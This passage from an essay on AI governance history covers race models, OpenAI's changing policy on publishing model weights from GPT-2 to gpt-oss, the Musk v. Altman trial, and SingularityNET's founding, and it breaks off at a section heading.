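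The 2013 model is also static, since each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have reason to follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Learning faster can still backfire when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

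In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest systems. This conflicts with the 2013 result less than it seems to, because learning that a rival is almost level may tempt a team to cut safety, while seeing that the rival has slowed down may give it the confidence to slow down too. A developer could let inspectors confirm that it has paused without publishing any code.

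The newer models also differ on whether a shared danger restrains the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared danger drops out of each side's calculation, so the fear of being beaten dominates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough danger rules out endless racing. The firms in that model can slow down and respond to each other over time, so how well restraint works depends partly on whether real developers can do the same.

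There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance, players were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but that result was statistically weak and depended on what had happened in the previous round. Since the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment doesn't test a race towards a shared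 disaster.

Other critics, writing in Lawfare, reject the picture of a race. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If they are right, a closed laboratory has a smaller lead to protect than Bostrom supposed, and would lose less by being open. However, his argument requires only that a developer could at some point lose something important by stopping for six months, not that anyone wins permanently.

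The most direct challenge is Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which finds that complete openness would slow the race. In its baseline, three laboratories get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

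Each laboratory hurries because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and because it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. If all three immediately publish every discovery about capabilities, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together, so each has reason to weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. They therefore slow down to the common pace.

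When no team has a lead, teams in the 2013 model take no safety precautions, while the race in Gan's model almost stops. Teams in the 2013 model can still pull ahead by skipping precautions. Gan rules out such shortcuts by fixing each laboratory's safety effort and assuming that every discovery is shared immediately. He acknowledges that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Openness may therefore be worse than either secrecy or full disclosure if it brings rivals close together but still lets them gain from a secret shortcut. OpenAI's 2015 promise was partial in this way, since it did not bind other laboratories.

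## How OpenAI stopped publishing its models, and what it released again

In April 2018 OpenAI said publicly in its Charter, a one-page statement of principles, that it expected to publish less. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing work on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to what Bostrom had recommended in 2016 and what Sutskever had told Musk privately in January of that year, although Sutskever had also mentioned recruitment.

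The Charter also changed what OpenAI intended to distribute. In 2015 the founders wanted as many people as possible to have AI, but in 2018 OpenAI promised instead to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. A developer has such influence only if it keeps some control over the system, so the new promise suits a closed AGI better than an open one.

### A promise to stop competing

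The Charter also addresses the worry about races. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In the 2013 race model, a credible promise of this kind could help a lot by lowering the teams' enmity. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and competitors seldom judge one another that favorably. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close first, so neither laboratory has to stop if the two are level. The model predicts the most danger in that case. The promise also wouldn't take effect if a rival hid its progress.

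It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. Altman published new principles in April 2026, and Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* reports that they omit the promise. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes a passage in which OpenAI imagines having to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would allow it to restrict access to its models. But OpenAI's website still linked to the old Charter in November 2026.

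### GPT-2

The Charter's forecast about publishing came true within a year. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore continue whatever a user writes. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of that size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

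In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might misuse it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. It quoted its Charter, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that this might be an early case. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build the same model themselves, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

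Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement, had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he and his co-authors thanked Allan Dafoe, who led AI governance research there, for his comments. Ideas about cautious publication could easily have reached OpenAI through them. But neither the Charter nor the announcement mentions Bostrom, Alexander or Goertzel, and the announcement draws its comparison from biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long debated how to publish dangerous findings.

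Over the next nine months OpenAI released all four sizes of the model:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, for research on detection | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a model contract for sharing with researchers | 6.72 |
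| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

The scores come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, who studied how convincing the text was. In their first study, a person picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the third GPT-2 model and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

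The second study, which produced the scores in the table, did not use a human editor. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that 200 people per model each read a story that GPT-2 had continued from the first sentence of a news report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, then rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Readers often explained away mistakes because the story sounded plausible, although one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

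In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI took the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model. This is reasonable for a single step but weak as a general rule, because a developer who compares each model only with the last could release something very dangerous through a series of small increases.

Detection got harder as the models grew. A simple detector, which looked at the words and pairs of words in a text, was right 88% of the time about the smallest model and 74% of the time about the largest. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, which OpenAI didn't consider good enough to use alone. If a website received a million posts a day and GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, a detector that misclassified 5% of each kind of post would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 human posts. OpenAI thought a working system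 might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

Someone determined to escape detection could also train the model further on texts they chose. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did this with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. In a small test, an existing detector caught far fewer of these texts than of ordinary GPT-2 texts.

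Misuse was possible, but OpenAI found little of it. It watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code for doing it. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by May. They warned that they couldn't see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

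### How other researchers reacted

Researchers disagreed about the decision. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful attention. The author didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended OpenAI. Some critics had pointed out that Photoshop also makes fakes possible, and the essayist replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

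Other developers copied the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of a similar model, GROVER, and Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

In August, Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues announced their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. They published its weights three months before OpenAI released the original. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article, neither student had a background in language modelling. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It conceded that once it had described the model and released a small version,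 it could no longer keep the large one from motivated people through secrecy.

The delay therefore lasted about six months in practice. Nobody can tell from the experiment whether those months prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse either while it withheld the model or after it released the larger versions. That could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The case does show that a laboratory can persuade others to be careful for a while, though as few as two students can end the arrangement.

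Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer offered the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### GPT-3, and a proposal to release something like it

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper explained a good deal about how OpenAI had built the model, but OpenAI did not release the weights, even in stages as it had with GPT-2. In June it began to offer access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get a reply.

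OpenAI's announcement of the API gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing its weights. Sales would pay for research, the model was too big and expensive for most small companies to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it, which it couldn't do once people had the weights. The first and third reasons are hard to separate, because controlling access lets OpenAI both charge customers and stop misuse.

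In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it the year before, an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Everyone else could still use the API. Fear of misuse might explain why OpenAI kept the weights from the public, but not why it gave one large investor rights that nobody else could buy.

Outsiders took about two years to release a model the size of GPT-3, compared with six months for GPT-2, probably because training one had become so much more expensive. Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, co-founded a volunteer group called EleutherAI in 2020 to build open models like GPT-3, and it released several that were smaller than GPT-3. In July 2022 an international group of researchers released the weights of BLOOM, which was slightly larger than GPT-3.

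By then OpenAI was considering a release of its own, for a reason it didn't make public. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do so before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. In the email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, he wrote that such releases discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

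In 2015 the founders had described openness as a way to prevent a few people from holding too much power. Here Altman proposed giving a model away to reduce the number of competitors. This could be defended on safety grounds, since Hoffman and Bostrom both thought that more competitors made a race more dangerous, but Altman doesn't make that argument in the passage Willison quotes. OpenAI did not release the model, though it had not stopped publishing weights altogether. Only days earlier, it had released the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition program.

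### GPT-4, and Sutskever's change of mind

OpenAI explained GPT-3's method but did not release its weights. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, architecture, dataset and training method, as well as the hardware and computing power used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

The technology site The Verge asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about the decision. He replied that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but would become more so. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI was a bad idea if it was going to be extremely powerful, and he expected this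 to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

Sutskever's admission suggests a sharper turn than the documents do. He had already recommended in 2016 that OpenAI become less open later, so the change by 2023 was mostly that he said so in public. His prediction also hasn't come true, since many companies, including OpenAI, publicly supported open weights in 2026.

Critics replied that the secrecy harmed science. Sawers (2025) quotes Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, who argued in 2023 that other scientists couldn't build on models whose details they didn't know. Goertzel and Pitt would have added that outsiders couldn't look for flaws in the design either. OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's dangers and how it had tested for them, which fits the Charter's plan to share safety research while publishing less of everything else. It also said it had spent six months making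 the model safer before release. This is some evidence that it used part of its lead as Bostrom hoped a leader would.

### The return to open weights in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The model performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. Later that month Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing course was not its highest priority.

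Two months later he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the reason was that start-ups and developers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't argue, as Musk and Altman had in 2015, that the world would be safer if more people had AI.

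Until April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Its new rules allow it to release a model with "high" capabilities if it judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had promised in 2018 to help a careful rival, but in 2025 it also reserved the right to adjust its own requirements, and possibly lower them, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

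OpenAI postponed the open model in July to run more safety tests, and Altman said he didn't know how long they would take. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Aidan Clark, who headed OpenAI's research for the model, wrote that it "can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

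OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The numbers in the names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* explains that OpenAI did not release the training data or the training code, and Fortune (2025) noted that the methods behind the company's most advanced models remained secret. With GPT-3, OpenAI had instead described the method publicly but withheld the model.

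### The worst-case study

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so tests of the released version may miss what people could turn it into. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore adapted gpt-oss themselves to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity, and published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

Even the adapted version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "high" threshold in both fields. Compared with other developers' existing open-weight models, the adapted version might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the models. The results also suggest that gpt-oss would have passed the old "medium" rule, so the April 2025 change doesn't explain the release.

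This test was more demanding than anything OpenAI did for GPT-2. The most similar work on that model was by Middlebury's researchers, and it covered only propaganda. But the test has two weaknesses. Part of the case for release rests on comparison with models that were already public, so each developer's release makes the next developer's look less harmful, just as the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made the largest GPT-2 look safe enough. OpenAI was also limited to the methods it had in 2025, while other people can keep the weights and try better methods indefinitely.

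### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI's later open-weight releases have mostly been tools for specific jobs. In October 2025 it released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which check messages against a website's own rules. They have the same permissive licence as gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case study. It reasoned in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* that the earlier results still applied because it had added no new data on biology or cybersecurity. By April 2026 it had also released Privacy Filter, which LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) describes as a model for removing personal details from text on the user's own computer.

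These tools help other developers protect their users, so they fit the Charter's plan to share safety work, but they don't spread much power. OpenAI has kept its most capable systems for its own services. It lists releases from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Terra between July and early November 2026, and describes none of them as open-weight.

OpenAI had a strong safety reason not to publish the weights of one of its models, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as a service with stronger safeguards. If it had published the weights, users could have trained those safeguards away.

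OpenAI's public position on other companies' open weights was less consistent that summer. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed laboratories stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The next day, journalists asked Brockman about a possible American ban on Chinese models. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), he replied that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". On 24 July a public letter in favour of open weights appeared, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* lists OpenAI as a signatory.

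These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because a company can oppose a ban and still want limits on the most dangerous models. But the letter's arguments are based on American leadership, competition and customers' control over their technology. OpenAI's case for open weights no longer seemed to depend on the founders' idea that many AIs would restrain a bad actor.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

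Safety best explains the decision about GPT-2. OpenAI had no product to protect. It said what it feared, monitored whether it was happening, and released everything but the dataset and training code within nine months. The announcement brought OpenAI a lot of publicity and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, but OpenAI could have had publicity without giving outside researchers nine months of access and reports.

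Both explanations fit OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 through an API, but only the commercial one fits Microsoft's licence. The clearest case of a commercial motive is the 2022 email, which concerns a plan to release a model. Whether OpenAI released or withheld a model therefore doesn't reliably show whether its motive was selfish.

Misuse doesn't explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameter count secret, because the number is useless to a spammer but can tell a rival laboratory something. Competition does explain it, and Sutskever said at the time that it was the main reason. Under Bostrom's argument, this secrecy could also serve safety, because a leader that helps its rivals catch up has less time for precautions. But a laboratory that cared only about profit would keep the same secrets. A laboratory that also cared about safety would give up some of its lead to be careful, and the six months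 of work on GPT-4 are the best evidence that OpenAI sometimes did.

Commercial pressure, from DeepSeek's success and customers' requests, seems to explain why OpenAI wanted an open model in 2025 after five years without one. Safety concerns seem to explain the delay in July and the worst-case study. By September 2026 the commercial pressure had grown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. It also found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese.

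Neither explanation accounts well for why OpenAI kept its old models unreleased. When it published gpt-oss, it had not released GPT-3, which was far weaker and five years old. Misuse can't have been the obstacle by then, and rivals had little left to learn from GPT-3. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought releasing an obsolete model was worth the work.

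## Musk v. Altman: what had OpenAI promised?

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning the promises on which he had helped found it. He withdrew that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, on the conditions, he said, that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The founders had often spoken about openness in 2015, and a court now had to consider whether any of those statements were binding.

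Fortune (2025) explained that the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. If a donor gives a hospital money for cancer research, the hospital holds the money for that purpose, and the donor may be able to sue if it builds a car park instead. A donor who gives for the hospital's general purposes creates no trust and has no such right.

### What OpenAI put in writing

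OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it, dates from 8 December 2015, three days before the public announcement. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. According to the certificate, OpenAI's technology will benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

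This is a weak promise. OpenAI only had to try to be open, and only where openness was "applicable". The certificate doesn't define that word, so in practice the directors would decide when it applied. The certificate is much stricter about money. It states without qualification that OpenAI is not organised for anyone's private gain, and it irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes.

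OpenAI went further in 2016, when it told the Internal Revenue Service that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission of OpenAI", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI also said it would share software under open-source licences.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to say it would seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, and removed the words "open source". A company can distribute a model by selling access to it, as OpenAI began to do with GPT-3 two months later. In July 2019 OpenAI had already given Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise a model, during which the model could not be open source. So for the nine months before the amendment, OpenAI had a contract not to open a model and a certificate under which it would seek to open its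 technology. The phrase "when applicable" may reconcile the two, but only if a commercial deal counts as a reason why openness doesn't apply.

In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had made general gifts with no conditions. Most of the money had passed through donor-advised funds, whose managers own the money once a donor pays it in, or through a charity linked to Y Combinator. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations. OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which it could do without publishing code.

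In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, leaving a trial to determine whether Musk attached his two conditions (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026).

Musk's case for the openness condition looks weaker than his case for the nonprofit one. In January 2016, five days before OpenAI received its first assets, he agreed with Sutskever that it didn't have to share its science. That will make it hard for him to show that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay open. He has better evidence for the nonprofit condition, because in September 2017 he threatened in writing to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit.

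Still, Musk wasn't alone in thinking that donors had paid for openness. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

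### Who would control OpenAI?

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would cost more than donors would give. They spent about six weeks that August and September discussing a for-profit company and soon faced the question of who would run it.

Musk wanted to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He pictured the board growing to 12 members, or about 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world.

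On 20 September Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit. They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also didn't understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

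Musk replied the same day, saying he'd had enough. He told the others they could leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would give no more money until they committed to staying. Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

The founders' 2015 argument was about the world outside OpenAI. Apart from Altman's plan for five people to settle hard cases, they hadn't said how to stop a laboratory that built AGI first from keeping it. Once they expected to need billions of dollars, somebody had to own shares and appoint directors, and the founders had reason to worry about each candidate among them. Hibbard had asked in 2016 how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good, and eighteen months later the founders were asking the same question about one another.

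Musk's promise to give up control later had the same weakness as OpenAI's plan to share its technology later. Sutskever and Brockman pointed out that he might change his mind as AGI got closer, when control would be worth most and the others would find it hardest to walk away.

Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained, were less high-minded. In September he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read as evidence that he intended to deceive. He might also not have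 made up his mind yet, and OpenAI did remain a nonprofit through 2018.

Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Tesla would have paid for the research, but the arrangement would also have tied AGI to a company that Musk ran. The others didn't agree, and he resigned from the board in February 2018.

### From a capped profit to a public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

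In principle, capping investors' profits kept the promise to share the benefits, since most of the money from an AGI that earned enormous sums would have gone to the nonprofit. But the caps were very high. Investors were entitled to more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit received its share. Microsoft could make up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion. For the $10 billion it agreed to invest in January 2023, the limit began at $60 billion and would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years, so the investment would have to grow very fast for many years to reach it.

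In February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from formal control. When OpenAI later proposed a restructuring along these lines, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected that the change would violate OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the charity's purpose. OpenAI changed course in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

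The critics weren't satisfied. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of the existing company had to put the mission above everything else, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation don't have to. The critics also couldn't tell whether the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival would still apply.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after signing a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's attorney general described the nonprofit's remaining powers in a statement that month. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, which partly answers the critics.

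OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits and announced that the foundation would own about 26% of the company. Whether this is better for the public depends on how much OpenAI earns. The foundation gets more under the new arrangement if OpenAI makes less than about $338 billion for its owners, and less if OpenAI makes more than that. At $250 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would now get $65 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9.75 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. These figures assume that the old caps would have stayed at $250 billion, and they exclude some extra shares that the foundation can claim if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold.

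So the foundation gave up most of the extreme windfall in return for a fair share of ordinary success. The trade makes sense for a charity that wants money soon, and OpenAI calls the foundation one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. But the trade fits the founding argument badly, because the founders worried about what would happen if AGI made its owners richer and more powerful than anyone before them.

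The foundation's control may also matter less than its legal powers suggest. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, the foundation's board and the company's board were identical in May 2026 except for one person. The foundation's board is therefore unlikely to block a risky release that the company's board has approved.

### The trial

Three claims reached the jury in Oakland in April 2026. Two accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and the third accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted them to give up as much as $134 billion and wanted Altman and Brockman removed. The jury's role was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision.

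KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk objected in his testimony to "stealing the charity", by which he meant letting the for-profit company overshadow the nonprofit and make its leaders rich. He said he had never objected to a for-profit company as such. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, and had to explain his notes about becoming a billionaire. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, that OpenAI had needed the money to compete with Google DeepMind, and that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it. They said he was suing to help xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023.

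The jury also heard that a young safety researcher had warned Musk at an all-hands meeting that a race for AGI could be unsafe, and that Musk had called him a "jackass". Gonzalez Rogers didn't let the AI researcher Stuart Russell tell jurors that AGI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable-trust claim.

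The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for Musk's claims as 5 August 2021 for the first, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. A claim was out of time if it had arisen before its date. Musk testified that he had realised what was happening in three phases, the last around 2022, but The Ringer (2026) notes that old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested he had known much earlier. In September 2020, for example, he complained publicly that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open". The remark helps to show that he thought OpenAI owed the world openness, but it also shows that he already thought OpenAI had stopped being open almost a year before the earliest cut-off.

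The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether openness was one of its terms, or whether OpenAI had broken it. The trial therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI kept its founding promise. Even a verdict on the merits would have covered only what OpenAI owed to one donor. The founders had addressed their announcement to the public, which was not a party to the case.

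Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. His prospects look poor, since appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding in this case, Fortune (2026) reported.

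### Musk and the "unipolar world"

By the time he sued, Musk had returned to his 2015 argument. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) quotes him explaining in July 2023 why he had founded xAI. He said that AGI seemed certain to happen, so he could only be a spectator or a participant, and that "You don't want to have a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI." The word "unipolar" resembles Bostrom's vocabulary, but it is also common in writing about international politics. Musk didn't need to borrow the argument, since he had been making it for eight years.

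But his remedy was now another company instead of a nonprofit, and he said the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking". A new competitor makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but it doesn't give ordinary people any power over AI, and if Bostrom is right about races, it leaves every laboratory less time to be careful. Musk's argument also applies to himself, since in 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which would have given him influence over two of the leading laboratories.

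After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", referring to competition among companies (Swift, 2026). Musk's own AI work is now part of SpaceX, a for-profit company that he controls.

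## SingularityNET: how the network works and what became of it

In 2017 Goertzel set out to turn parts of his 2012 argument into working software with SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs sell services to people and to one another. The OpenCog Foundation, the robot maker Hanson Robotics and the blockchain engineering consultancy Vulpem formed the foundation that runs it, according to the community site Built on Cardano. Goertzel, who was also Hanson Robotics' chief scientist, became chief executive. The Innovator (2017) names Simone Giacomelli as a co-founder.

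The 2012 paper and SingularityNET are directly connected through Goertzel, who co-wrote the paper and, according to his own biography, leads the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation. SingularityNET's early documentation described agents built with OpenCog working alongside others built with Google's TensorFlow. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt had also cited Bitcoin as a network that worked well without a centre. By then, the arrival of the web had already convinced Goertzel that AI should run on machines all over the world with no central owner, as he told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast episode.

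### The token sale

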